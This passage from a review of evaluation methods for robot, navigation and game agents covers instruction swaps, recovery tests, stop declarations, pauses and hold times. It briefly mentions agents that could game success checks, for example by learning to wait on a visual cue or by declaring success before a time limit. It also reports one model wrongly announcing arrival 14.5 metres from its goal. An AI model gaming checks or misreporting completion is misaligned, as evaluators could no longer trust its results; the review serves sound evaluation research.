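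A success after the change still doesn't prove that the new instruction caused it. To test whether it did, Jiang, Paris and colleagues used matched continuations, which are two runs from the same saved state that differ only in the instruction. One run kept the old instruction and the other received the new one. Both had the same number of actions, and the evaluator checked both for the new goal. The comparison covered 94 pairs from selected tasks, 46 with π0.5 and 48 with DM0.5, another vision-language-action policy.

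| When the new goal held for ten observations | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Under both instructions | 37 |
| Only under the new instruction | 3 |
| Only under the old instruction | 0 |
| Under neither | 54 |

The new goal therefore held in 40 runs with the new instruction and 37 runs with the old one. If someone saw one of these 77 passes and guessed that the robot had received the new instruction, they would be right only 52% of the time.

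The final state was more informative. Five runs with the new instruction still met the new goal at the last step, and no run with the old instruction did. These numbers are small. If the instruction made no difference and the pairs were independent, all five differences would be in the same direction about one time in 16.

All 37 pairs in which the goal held under both instructions involved a change to the required final state. Jiang, Paris and colleagues give the example of a robot that leaves a drawer open for a while and then continues to close it. While it is open, the drawer meets the new goal, even though the robot is still carrying out the old task.

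The full benchmark shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Each policy had 450 scheduled runs with a change to the final state.

| Policy | New goal held for ten observations | New goal met at the end |
|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 64.9% (about 292 runs) | 0.22% (1 run) |
| π0.5 | 62.9% (about 283 runs) | 0.67% (3 runs) |

Ten observations last about half a second, whereas a three-second hold would require 60. DTU-Bench is strong evidence against very short holds, but it does not show that a hold of several seconds would also fail. The hold has to outlast the longest time that another task would keep the condition true. A drawer could stay open for several seconds during another task, because the robot may have to finish with the contents before closing it.

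The final check also worked better because the two goals were incompatible. A drawer cannot be open and closed at once, so a robot that finished the old task would fail the new one at the end. If the goals had been compatible, a robot could have met both without responding to the change.

An agent can achieve a lasting result even if it responds slowly to a new instruction. In one task, the instruction changed from putting away alphabet soup to putting away cream cheese. DM0.5 met the new goal for ten observations in 4 of 15 runs within 300 actions, and in all 15 within 600. In every run, it finished putting away the soup first. Among successful runs with a change of object, DM0.5 completed the old goal first in 184 of 192, and π0.5 in 9 of 10. An evaluator that checked only whether the cheese stayed in place would miss this delay.

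An action the robot omits can be better evidence. In another task, the instruction changed from putting cream cheese and butter in the basket to putting cream cheese and soup in it. DM0.5 left the cheese in the basket and added the soup but not the butter. The old instruction called for butter, so its omission suggests that the new instruction had taken effect.

### Swapping the instruction

Matched continuations change the instruction partway through a task, but an evaluator can also give a different instruction from the start. Fang and colleagues wrote new instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes. Each new task was possible, but the policy had rarely or never practised it in that scene. The researchers recorded whether the robot did the new task or the one it had practised there.

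| Policy | Completed the new task | Completed the practised task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The right-hand column shows that these policies often completed a recognisable task that nobody had asked for. A policy that couldn't do the new task might have failed at everything. In a further test, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the practised task required. Average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%, which suggests that the familiar object had been drawing the policies away from tasks they could do.

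The result of a swap test applies only to the situation tested. Jiang, Paris and colleagues tested π0.5 and DM0.5 with two objects, swapping the instruction, the positions of the objects and the posture of the arm. When the arm started from where it had been when the instruction changed, both policies first touched the nearer object in all 40 tests each, whether or not it was the one named. When the arm started from a neutral posture, DM0.5 first touched the named object in all 40 tests and π0.5 did so in 29. Xie and Alanwar found a similar difference within a single policy that they trained on two kinds of scene. It followed the instruction 98% of the time in scenes where only the instruction identified the task, but never did so in scenes where the layout identified the task.

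A swap is most informative when the alternative is about as easy as the original task. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) designed scenes with several objects that a robot could pick up equally well, only one of which matches the instruction. The scenes in their swap test had six objects, so a policy that chose one at random would be right about 17% of the time.

With the original instruction, π0.5 reached the named object in 74% of scenes and lifted it in 48%. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, π0.5 reached that one in 72% and lifted it in 53%. The instruction clearly affected which object the robot chose.

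The instruction had much less effect on whether the robot picked up anything. When Zhao and colleagues left the instruction empty, π0.5 still reached an object in every scene and lifted one in 64%. When they named an object that was not there, it reached an object in 99% of scenes and lifted one in 66%. These runs always continued to the time limit, while runs with a valid target could end at the first successful lift, so their lifting rates are not directly comparable. Still, a robot that picks up an object after an empty instruction may keep holding it, and a hold requirement would count that as a stable lift.

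A policy can pass a swap test without understanding how the instruction applies to the scene. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a policy can respond to both the words and the image but fail to combine them. It may have learned one movement for each instruction, which would be enough to pass a swap between practised instructions. An evaluator can check for this by keeping the instruction the same and changing the scene so that a different action is required.

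### Disturbing the result

Another test is to undo the result and watch what the agent does. Philosophers have long treated corrective responses as a sign of goal-directedness. Ernest Nagel described two such signs, which Bedau summarises. A system is plastic if it can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts its behaviour when something threatens to stop it from reaching that state.

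Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence in this sense as the tendency to return to a trajectory, which requires something to have pushed the system off course. Persistence in SIMA 2's evaluation is different. A map that stays on the screen for several seconds has lasted, but if nothing happened that might have closed it, the agent has had no chance to show persistence in Nagel's sense.

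*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) includes a task with the instruction "Put the doll in the green bowl." After the robot lets go, a tester moves the bowl, and the arm has to correct the result. A persistence requirement alone would only restart its counter when the bowl moved. The disturbance test also provides evidence about whether the robot is pursuing the goal, because a robot that was repeating a practised movement would not be expected to put the doll back.

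Another task in the same set helps to identify which goal the robot is pursuing. The robot has to pick up a container, and the tester removes the one it is grasping. The robot passes if it picks up another. A robot that kept returning to the empty spot would seem to be pursuing that location or that particular container, rather than any container.

Several benchmarks now test recovery during a task. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 situations in which a robot's actions have gone wrong, for example because it has lost its grip or displaced an object. The benchmark recreates each one by replaying the recorded actions, then lets a policy continue with the original instruction. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) similarly starts policies from recorded failures and checks whether they can still meet the original goal.

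On LIBERO, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of attempts from the normal starting state but only 48.00% from the disrupted states. Of the six policies, π0.5 had the best recovery rate, 64.40%, compared with 94.17% from the normal start. Li, Zhao and colleagues kept only disrupted states from which a set of reference policies had recovered between 10% and 90% of the time, so these rates do not apply to ordinary slips. They do show that a high score from the normal start is a poor predictor of how a policy responds when its progress is undone.

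A policy that fails to recover may still have had a goal. On RoboTwin, another set of simulated tasks, policies recovered from situations caused by their own failures in only 15% to 20% of attempts. In each group of situations, the best alternative policy recovered 58% to 70% of the time. Recovery was therefore possible, but the original policies may have lacked the skill to do it.

Recovery also does not always prove that there is a goal. Bedau's counterexample is a marble in a bowl. It rolls back to the bottom after a push in any direction, so it is both plastic and persistent, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that more than one independent variable govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature. It meets a simple version of the requirement but is no more goal-directed than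 an ordinary pendulum. Bedau traces the problem to the attempt to define goal-directedness without reference to value.

In a robot test, the evaluator can exclude the simplest of these cases by repeating the disturbance with the robot switched off. If the mug slides back into place anyway, the shape of the plate explains the recovery.

An evaluator could also change what the agent's actions do. According to *Discovering Agents*, a system that is not an agent can happen to be ideal for producing an outcome, but it does not typically adapt when circumstances change. A rock may be exactly the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. In a game, the evaluator could change which key opens the map. An agent that looked for another way to open the map would give better evidence of pursuing that goal than one that kept pressing the old key.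 As with recovery, a failure could also mean that the agent had never learned how to adapt.

### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

Some researchers have tried to turn such tests into a measurement, which is difficult partly because they must separate purpose from ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a measure by Everitt and colleagues that accounts for an agent's relevant capabilities, so that it does not penalise the agent for failing at something it cannot do. They found that goal-directedness in language models differed measurably from task performance and generalised across tasks.

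DTU-Bench shows why ability matters. After a robot had grasped the first object, π0.5 carried out a new instruction to move a different object in only 1 of 50 runs, and DM0.5 in 4 of 50. Jiang, Paris and colleagues then added a simple script that opened the gripper and moved the arm back before the policy continued. Success rose to 19 of 50 runs for π0.5 and 24 of 50 for DM0.5. The earlier failures therefore did not show that the policies were unable to use the new instruction, since many runs succeeded once the old object was out of the gripper.

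*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a method for analysing a recorded attempt. The method calculates agency, which is how much the agent's choices could affect the chance of the outcome, and an intention quotient, which reflects how close those choices came to the best ones for producing that outcome. If the recording is inconclusive, the method generates similar scenarios and calculates both quantities for those too. It stops when it has enough evidence or reaches a limit set by the user.

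Lasting success is better evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal if the agent could easily have undone it. For example, a map that stays open is more informative than a bowl that stays in place after the agent can no longer reach it, because the agent could have closed the map with a single key press.

In principle, experiments on behaviour alone can identify an agent's goal, but only under demanding conditions. According to the 2026 evaluation of language-model agents, the observer must have full information and be able to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to those environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions, so the researchers also look for representations of the goal inside the model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also studies models' internals. Its researchers intervene on a model, then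 use another model to judge whether the output matches the sub-goal they were aiming for.

### What a hold adds without these tests

On its own, a successful hold shows that nothing the agent did during those seconds ended the result. This is some evidence of purpose when the goal is to open a map screen, because an agent busy with something else would probably have closed the map soon, but it is almost no evidence when the goal is to collect wood. Neither result shows that the agent would have behaved differently under another instruction.

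An evaluator can estimate how much lasting success depends on the instruction without building a new benchmark. It can load the same starting state, give the agent other instructions, such as "open the inventory", and apply the map check to those runs too. Suppose the map stays open for the full hold in 80% of runs with the instruction "open the map". If it does so in only 5% of runs with other instructions, the instruction explains most of the successes. If it does so in 75%, the agent usually ends up on the map screen whatever it is told to do, and a longer hold might not change that.

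## What do stopping and pausing reveal about the agent?

An agent can pursue a goal without recognising when it has reached it. A robot might walk to whichever room someone names and then continue down the corridor. To test whether an agent recognises success, an evaluator has to observe what it does once the success condition is true. Navigation tests usually require the agent to declare a stop at that point. SIMA 2's keys and mouse movements include no command for declaring a task finished, so the SIMA Team looks for a pause instead. Either signal is better evidence of recognition than a lasting result. But an agent can also stop in the right place for the wrong reason or pause for reasons unrelated to the task.

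### The DONE action

Navigation researchers noticed the weakness of first detection years before SIMA 2. In some early tests of agents that find their way through simulated buildings, the evaluator recorded a success as soon as the agent came close enough to its destination. A working group trying to agree on common standards for the field advised against this in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The group wrote that the agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal", and objected that such a test does not check whether the agent understood that it had arrived.

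"On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents" recommends giving the agent a DONE action in addition to moving and turning. When the agent chooses DONE, the episode ends and the evaluator measures the distance to the goal along the shortest walkable path, so that standing on the wrong side of a wall does not count as being close. The agent succeeds if that distance is below a threshold, by default twice the width of its body. It fails if it never chooses DONE, even if it came close to the goal, and if it chooses DONE too far away, it gets no credit for having been closer earlier.

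This makes luck much less useful. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and happens to spend five of them crossing the goal area. It passes under the first-detection rule. If it must instead declare DONE and does so at a random step, it has a 5% chance of passing, and it cannot try again because a wrong declaration ends the episode. Under a persistence requirement, by contrast, an agent can usually visit the goal state as often as time allows.

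Anderson and colleagues also proposed a score that penalises wandering, called success weighted by path length. A failed episode scores 0. A successful one scores the length of the shortest path to the goal divided by the distance the agent walked, capped at 1, and the overall score is the average across episodes. An agent that stops correctly after walking twice as far as necessary scores 0.5 for that episode. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) point out in *ObjectNav Revisited* that turning on the spot adds nothing to the distance. An agent can therefore look around before it declares a stop without lowering this score.

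Batra and colleagues wrote standards for ObjectNav, a task in which an agent must find an object of a given type, such as a chair, in a building it has never seen. They list four conditions for success. The agent must be somewhere its body fits, be within about a metre of the object, have the object in view, and issue a stop there. They call the stop condition "intentionality" because it indicates that the agent "believes" (their quotation marks) it has reached the object.

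Stopping reveals less about an agent than the term "intentionality" suggests. An agent that always declared a stop after forty steps would meet the intentionality condition every time, and it would pass whenever a chair happened to be nearby. Requiring the object to be in view helps, but Batra and colleagues suggest starting with a lenient test in which a single visible pixel is enough. They also describe a variant, which the 2020 Habitat navigation challenge used, in which the agent only has to stop where it could see the object if it turned. Under that variant, an agent could succeed by stopping with its back to a chair it had never seen.

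### Stopping too early and failing to stop

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of stopping error. Stop-Failure (Positive) measures how often the agent ends the episode when the goal is out of range. Stop-Failure (Negative) measures how often the agent does not end the episode, as a share of the times the goal is in range.

Suppose that an agent attempts 100 episodes, with these invented results:

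| What the agent did | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Reached the goal area and stopped there | 50 |
| Reached the goal area, left it and stopped elsewhere | 10 |
| Reached the goal area but never declared a stop | 10 |
| Never reached the goal area and stopped elsewhere | 20 |
| Never reached the goal area and never declared a stop | 10 |

Of the 80 stops the agent declared, 30 (37.5%) were in the wrong place. It reached the goal area in 70 episodes but failed to stop there in 20 of them (29%). Either figure can be misleading by itself, because an agent that never stops makes no wrong stops, and one that stops immediately rarely reaches a goal it could miss.

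Under oracle stopping, this agent would succeed in all 70 episodes in which it reached the goal area. Researchers who study vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows written directions through a building, routinely report this figure as the oracle success rate, next to the actual success rate. The gap between the two rates, which is 20 points here, is often taken as a measure of how badly the agent recognises its destination. The gap can overstate this problem, because an agent may cross the goal area without ever facing the landmark that identifies it. It also leaves out the 20 episodes in which the agent declared a stop without ever having come near the goal.

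Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained agents in clean simulated apartments, then tested them with blurred cameras or with movements that drifted to one side. In one task, the agent had the coordinates of its destination, a position sensor and a compass, so it could work out when it had arrived whatever the room looked like. Oracle stopping made no significant difference to its success rate. In ObjectNav, the agent had no position sensor and had to recognise the target object by sight. The table shows the ObjectNav results, and its last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of reached goals at which the agent also stopped.

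| ObjectNav test | Actual success | Success with oracle stopping | Share of reached goals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 31.1% | 38.2% | 81% |
| Drifting movement | 29.7% | 37.4% | 79% |
| Drifting movement and blurred camera | 4.6% | 18.5% | 25% |

Drift alone barely changed how often the agent stopped at an object it had reached. When the researchers also blurred the camera, that rate fell from 79% to 25%, so the agent's stops must have depended on what it saw. An agent that stopped after a fixed number of steps would not have reacted to the blur like this.

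In *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation*, Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues (2021) found a similar weakness in an agent that predicts the layout of rooms it has not yet seen. On 795 difficult episodes, oracle stopping raised its success rate from 32.7% to 50.8%. When the agent was given perfect paths to the places it chose to visit, oracle stopping raised the rate from 50.4% to 80.5%. Poor stopping lowered the success rate more with perfect paths, by 30 points rather than 18, because the agent reached more goals that it then failed to recognise.

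### Current agents stop, but sometimes in the wrong place

The best recent agents rarely walk past a goal. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra written directions for 100 routes through simulated buildings, without training it for navigation. The model saw one camera image at a time and chose when to look, how to move and when to stop. It could take up to 500 small actions, such as moving forward 25 centimetres or turning 15 degrees. To succeed, it had to declare a stop less than 3 metres from the goal. The researchers ran all 100 routes three times with the model's "ultra" reasoning setting.

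| Result | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the goal area | 79 | 81 | 84 |
| Entered the goal area but failed | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Never entered the goal area | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Over the three runs, the model entered the goal area 251 times and stopped there 244 times, or 97% of the time. This would suggest excellent recognition if the model did not also stop in most of its failures. It declared a stop in 96 to 99 attempts per run, so at least 47 of its 56 failures ended with a declared stop, and about one stop in six was in the wrong place. Because the model stops almost whatever happens, a stop alone is weak evidence that it has arrived.

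Many of those stops were far from the goal. In each run, 10 to 13 failures ended at least 5 metres away, and 5 to 8 of them ended more than 10 metres away. One set of directions led to a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas, next to the entrance to a dining room. In one run the model found a fireplace and some pale seating, stopped 14.5 metres from the goal and reported that it had arrived. On another route it passed through the goal area, then stopped 12.3 metres away and reported a fire extinguisher beside a doorway. It completed both routes in the other two runs.

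In these cases the model seems to have sensibly checked whether the view matched the directions, but accepted a partial match. Some of its correct stops may rest on equally partial matches, in buildings that happen to have only one fireplace. Dai and colleagues recommend checking the final location against the whole route and instruction rather than a single landmark.

Other systems show the same improvement. *Ask to Evolve* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for many of them on the same benchmark, Room-to-Room in continuous environments. The table compares a few of these with GPT-6 Astra's results from Dai and colleagues. The evaluations used different sets of routes, so small differences mean little.

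| System | Entered the goal area | Stopped in it | Share of reached goals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, an early baseline | 40.0% | 32.0% | 80% |
| NaVid | 49.1% | 37.4% | 76% |
| P2DNav | 65.0% | 50.0% | 77% |
| Qwen-RobotNav-8B | 78.5% | 72.1% | 92% |
| NavGPT-3 | 87.0% | 81.5% | 94% |
| ASENA | 90.0% | 87.0% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.7% | 81.3% | 97% |

Sheng and colleagues' system, EvoLife, also uses GPT-6 Astra but gives it more cameras, a depth sensor and its position. It succeeded on 86 of 100 routes without help, and on all 100 when it could ask a guide questions. The guide was a separate session of the same model that had access to the agent's position, the goal and the shortest path, and it answered with directions and landmarks. A correct stop after such a conversation is weaker evidence that the agent recognised the place, because the guide may have told it that it had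 arrived. On a second visit, the agent couldn't ask questions but had its notes, pictures and conversations from the first, and it again succeeded on every route.

### Checking a stop before it counts

Some developers no longer let the model end the episode directly. In the system that Chen, Che and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessVLN*, describe, the model can only request a stop, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out. The program applies three checks:

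- The semantic check asks whether the camera images support the claim that this is the right object or landmark.
- The geometric check asks whether it is close enough, which means within 2.5 metres by a fresh depth reading or, if that reading is missing or unreliable, within 1 metre of its estimated position on the map.
- The progress check asks whether the agent has completed the rest of the task.

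If any check fails, the program records the rejected request and the agent looks again, moves closer or turns back. In one episode the agent was looking for a picture and asked to stop at step 216. Its map put the picture 40 centimetres away, but the depth sensor measured 4.65 metres, so the program refused. The agent kept searching and stopped successfully at step 430.

Across many episodes, the checks helped only a little. On two sets of 100 episodes, one with written routes and one with object searches, they raised the success rate by 2 points on each set. The oracle success rate also rose, by 1 point on the routes and 3 on the searches. The gap between the two rates went from 20 to 19 points on the routes and from 18 to 19 on the searches, so the agent still reached the goal but failed the episode about as often. Doubling the limit on the written routes from 500 to 1,000 steps did not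 close the gap either. It raised the success rate by 3 points and the oracle success rate by 4.

One likely reason is that the program checks the agent's distance from the target the model has chosen. In one episode, the directions were to go downstairs and enter the room on the left. The program let the agent stop 0.998 metres from the chosen target, just inside the 1-metre limit, although the agent was 6.48 metres from the real goal.

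When a program checks requests to stop, an accepted stop depends on both the model's judgement and the program's decision. An evaluator who wants to measure the model's judgement alone would have to count every request to stop, including those the program refused.

### When the only signal is stillness

SIMA 2's text-duration rule detects a pause only indirectly. For a subset of tasks, the SIMA Team also tests for stillness directly, by capping the number of actions the agent may perform after completing the task. In general form, the agent passes if

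$$\sum_{t^* < t \le t^*+w} a(t) \;\le\; m$$

where $t^*$ is the moment when the success condition becomes true, $a(t)$ is the number of actions the agent performs at time $t$, $w$ is how long the evaluator keeps watching, and $m$ is the cap.

A cap on actions after the task is complete works even for outcomes that persist on their own, where a hold time is useless. An agent that keeps swinging its axe after collecting wood soon exceeds the cap. To be fair, the cap probably has to be above zero, because an agent such as SIMA 2 outputs its actions in chunks. If an early key press in a chunk completes the task, the agent may perform the remaining key presses before it receives an image of the result.

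The SIMA Team gives two purposes for the cap. One is to gauge whether the agent recognises that it has completed the task. The other is to leave the game as the user last saw it between instructions in an interactive session, because an agent that keeps acting may wander off, use up materials or close the menu that the next instruction refers to. An agent that pauses out of habit serves this second purpose just as well as one that recognises it has finished.

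Other evaluators have deliberately not measured whether agents stop. *WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) tested early agents that operate websites. The agents often had trouble stopping and sometimes clicked the same element dozens of times, so Li and Waldo added time limits and, for some tasks, a limit on the number of recorded interactions. They then measured whether an agent could do a task, but not whether it could stop afterwards, which the SIMA Team's cap does measure.

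A pause can be evidence that an agent recognizes it has finished, because tasks have time limits and an agent that still has work to do loses time by doing nothing. If the agent was busy until the success condition became true and went still just afterward, recognition is a natural explanation for the timing.

A pause right after success is less likely to be chance if the agent is usually busy. If an agent presses keys at random moments, at an average rate of $r$ per second, the probability that it presses nothing for three seconds is $e^{-3r}$. For an agent that averages two presses per second, this is about 0.25%, so a three-second pause right after success is very unlikely to be chance. For one that averages a press every two seconds, it is 22%. Real agents act in bursts, so an evaluator would get a better estimate by counting how often the agent pauses for that long at other times.

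A pause is also a weaker commitment than DONE, because an agent that pauses too early can start moving again, while one that wrongly issues DONE fails the episode. And the evaluator has to decide how long a gap between actions counts as a pause, whereas DONE has an exact time.

### Why an agent might go still

SIMA 2 pauses at least partly because the SIMA Team trained it to. The team prepared a relatively small set of high-quality examples, each showing a successful attempt at a single instruction. They included time steps with no action (no-ops) so that the agent would stay still after completing a task. An agent that recognised completion just as well but had never seen such examples might keep moving and exceed the cap.

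Developers also train agents to declare a stop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 10 for ending an episode successfully and deducted 0.01 for each step, so the agents had an incentive to learn when to stop.

An agent trained to go still when a task is finished may still recognize that the task is finished. Training explains why it goes still, but not how it can tell when to do so. Children taught to put up a hand when they finish a puzzle still have to notice that the puzzle is complete. SIMA 2 likewise has to go still at the right moment in situations it has not seen, since its evaluations begin from saved game states that are not in its training data. To do this, it must have access to something that distinguishes the finished state from the unfinished one.

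That something may not be the result itself. In the training examples, completion goes together with other things that an agent could learn to use:

- A message may appear on the screen.
- The agent may have reached the end of a familiar sequence of actions, such as the usual number of axe swings.
- A typical amount of time may have passed since the instruction.

An agent that relies on one of these will pause at the right time as long as the game behaves as usual.

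Some pauses have nothing to do with completion. Because the games run in real time, a slow model leaves gaps between its actions. An evaluator with access to the agent's output can distinguish these gaps from chosen pauses, in which the model outputs a no-op. But a chosen pause can also mean that the agent is confused, or that it is waiting for a door to open or an animation to finish. An agent may also pause to read a menu it has opened, whether or not the instruction named that menu.

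### Testing what the agent responds to

An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by separating the result from the signals that usually accompany it. Suppose the instruction is "collect wood". When the agent has chopped for long enough, the game shows a message that it has received wood, and a counter in the corner goes up. SIMA 2 sees only the screen, so the evaluator can edit the frames before the agent receives them, for example by covering the message with a patch of background. The evaluator's own text detector would still read the original frames.

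The table shows what each explanation predicts the agent will do in three such tests. In the second test, the false message appears before the agent has made its usual number of swings.

| Why the agent goes still | Wood arrives, message hidden | False message, no wood | Usual number of swings, no wood or message |
|---|---|---|---|
| It detects the wood | Goes still | Keeps chopping | Keeps chopping |
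| It responds to the message | Keeps chopping | Goes still | Keeps chopping |
| It has finished a practised sequence | Goes still | Keeps chopping for now | Goes still |
| The model is slow | Pauses as often as usual | Pauses as often as usual | Pauses as often as usual |

The evaluator has to leave some sign of the result visible, because even an attentive person might keep chopping if both the message and the counter were hidden. A false message can also mislead people, since players normally have no reason to doubt a game's messages. An agent that stops acting after a false message reveals that it relies on such messages, which may be good evidence in an unaltered game. It would be more worrying if the agent trusted the message while the counter plainly stayed at zero.

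Navigation studies already include rough versions of both manipulations. When its camera was blurred, hiding the object's appearance, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' agent mostly failed to stop at objects it had reached. A second fireplace is a false sign of arrival, and GPT-6 Astra appears to have mistaken one for its target.

Comparing pauses after success with pauses after failure requires no editing. Suppose an agent stays still for three seconds after 80% of its successes. If it also does so after 5% of comparable failures, a pause multiplies the odds of success by 16. If it does so after 60% of them, a pause multiplies the odds by only 1.3. The failures must closely resemble successes, because an agent walking across a field is unlikely to pause whether or not it recognizes success. For "open the map", the best comparison is a run in which the agent has opened the inventory by mistake.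 If it pauses as often there as it does after opening the map, it is probably responding to menus in general.

The evaluator can also set tasks whose success condition is never met. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, does this on simulated websites. The agent watches a site such as an inbox or a stock-trading page and has to respond when a particular event happens, such as a photograph reaching 100 likes. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the simulation ends, by default after ten minutes. Without these tasks, an agent that knew the time limit could score well by declaring success just before the end.

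Maldaner and colleagues tested three models separately with each of two waiting tools. One, sleep, made the agent wait for a set number of seconds. The other, wait_for, checked the page every second and queried the model about any changes. In five of the six combinations, the agent passed at least 95% of the tasks in which nothing happened. The exception was GPT-5.4 with sleep, which passed 70%. The same model passed at least 95% with wait_for, so premature stopping can depend on an agent's tools as well as its model.

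An agent can also be patient without recognising when something has happened. Nothing happened in 20 of the 100 tasks, so an agent that waited forever would pass those 20 and fail the other 80. GPT-4o with the sleep tool passed 19 or 20 of the 20, but only 46 of the full 100, which means it passed about a third of the tasks where there was something to notice. A comparable test for a game agent would be to assign "collect wood" in both a forest and a desert. An agent that recognises completion should stop acting in the forest once it has the wood, but should not behave as if it had finished in the desert.

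An agent may stop acting during a long uneventful stretch because it has given up, which can look the same as finishing. When GPT-5.4 stopped too early in SentinelBench, it used the form that the benchmark treats as a declaration of completion, but it sometimes accurately reported in the form that it had not found what it was looking for. An evaluator could avoid this ambiguity by giving the agent separate ways to report that it has finished and that it cannot finish.

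The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 can also send the user a message when it has completed a task. Comparing these messages with its pauses would help to distinguish finishing from waiting or giving up. However, the messages and pauses would not be independent evidence, because SIMA 2 learned when to stay still and what to say from the same examples. A Gemini model wrote the dialogue in those examples to match successful attempts. It would therefore be worth trying the hidden and false messages from the wood test on SIMA 2's reports of completion too.

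## When does a persistence requirement misjudge an agent, and how should it be set?

A persistence requirement can fail an agent that did what the instruction asked. The sign of success may disappear by itself before the required hold time ends, the time limit may be too short for the agent to wait, or the agent may move on because nobody told it to wait. If developers also train the agent on the same check, it can learn to wait when the sign of success appears without learning the task. A designer can avoid many of these errors by first measuring how long accidental and deliberate successes last, and then choosing a hold time.

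### Tasks that should not have a hold

The SIMA Team limits its several-second rule to "applicable tasks", which could hardly include some of the skills it lists, such as "lick a tire" and "get launched by a fan". One of its demonstrations includes the instruction "Jump". A jump is an event, so the agent succeeds once the character jumps, even though the character soon lands. If the success condition is "the character is in the air" and the hold time is three seconds, every ordinary jump fails.

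When a task calls for an event rather than a lasting state, the test should check what happened and when. *Intercepting the Future* (2026), which evaluates robots on moving objects, uses both persistence tests and event tests. A robot that picks up an object has to lift it at least 10 centimetres and hold it for three seconds. A robot that stops a rolling ball passes if the ball's speed falls below 10% of its earlier speed within half a second of first contact. In air hockey, the puck only has to bounce back after the paddle strikes it, so requiring it to stay in place would make no sense. The ball and puck tests also count an outcome only if it follows the robot's contact, so a ball that rolls to a halt by itself does not pass.

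Such a test can still cap the number of later actions. The cap would allow an agent to jump once and stand still, but not to hop continuously.

Messages that disappear by themselves cause a different error. If a game displays "Wood received" for four seconds, every agent that collects wood passes a three-second hold, whatever it does next, and none passes a five-second hold, so the hold measures the game's timer in both cases. If a new message replaces the old one, an agent that quickly picks up a second item could fail for doing more than the instruction asked. Checking the number of logs in the inventory would be more reliable, and an action cap could then test whether the agent stops.

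A persistence requirement can misjudge an agent when the environment changes after the agent reaches its goal. The SIMA Team's navigation examples include "go to your pet". If the pet wanders away, an agent that arrives and pauses will soon be too far from it, while an agent that keeps following the pet satisfies the requirement but never pauses. A designer could keep the pet still, or measure the distance when the agent first stops.

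A designer can sometimes reword a task so that success depends on a lasting state instead of a momentary event. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, a robot has to push a puck once so that it comes to rest inside a scoring region. Because the puck stays there after the push, the task can meet a requirement that success last one second.

### A stove that was off for half a second

A brief success can also disappear before the evaluator checks for it. *DynaHarness* (2026) describes a control system that supervises the robot policy π0.5 and can replace it with other skills. In one LIBERO task, the robot had to turn off a stove. The policy turned the knob off at control step 44 and had turned it back on by step 55, so at 20 steps per second the stove was off for about 0.55 seconds.

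A program that checks every 20 steps can easily miss this. Checks at steps 40 and 60, for example, would both find the stove on. *DynaHarness* reports 20 replays of the task under each of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Check every 20 steps, without latching | 25% |
| Policy alone, without the supervising system | 80% |
| Check after each short chunk of actions, with latching | 95% |

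The jump from 25% to 95% reflects both latching (remembering the first true reading) and more frequent checks, so it does not isolate the effect of latching. In a separate experiment that kept the frequency of checks fixed, the success rate was 73.1% over 800 episodes with latching and 69.6% over 800 without. The success condition became true and then false again in 131 of 800 episodes, so brief successes were common on other tasks too. Latching still misses a success that begins and ends between two checks.

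Some of the extra successes may have ended with the stove on. In *DynaHarness*, a remembered success ends the robot's current command. If the supervising system reads it at step 50, it can stop the policy before the knob goes back on, but by step 56 the stove is already on again and the remembered success still counts. Part of the benefit also resembles oracle stopping, because the stop signal comes from the benchmark's own success check, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

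Latching is appropriate for events and for intermediate stages that a later stage has to undo. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of robot instructions, permanently records some stages of its stapler tasks. Some of its other tasks need both latching and a lasting result. In these, the robot has to place an object and later press a bell. The bell doesn't have to stay pressed, but the object must still be in place when the evaluator records success.

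Someone who says "turn off the stove" wants the stove to stay off. A program that permanently records success at the first "off" reading has the same problem as first detection, because it can pass a stove that was off only briefly. It is better to check the stove at every control step and permanently record success only after it has stayed off for, say, one second. A slower supervising system can then read the result whenever it is ready, and a stove that was off for only 0.55 seconds does not pass. A final check is still necessary if the robot could turn the stove on again later.

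### Holds inside a time limit

When the hold has to finish within the time limit, the agent has less time to do the task. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks gives a robot five seconds to close a loaded drawer, but the robot has to close it within four to leave time for the one-second hold.

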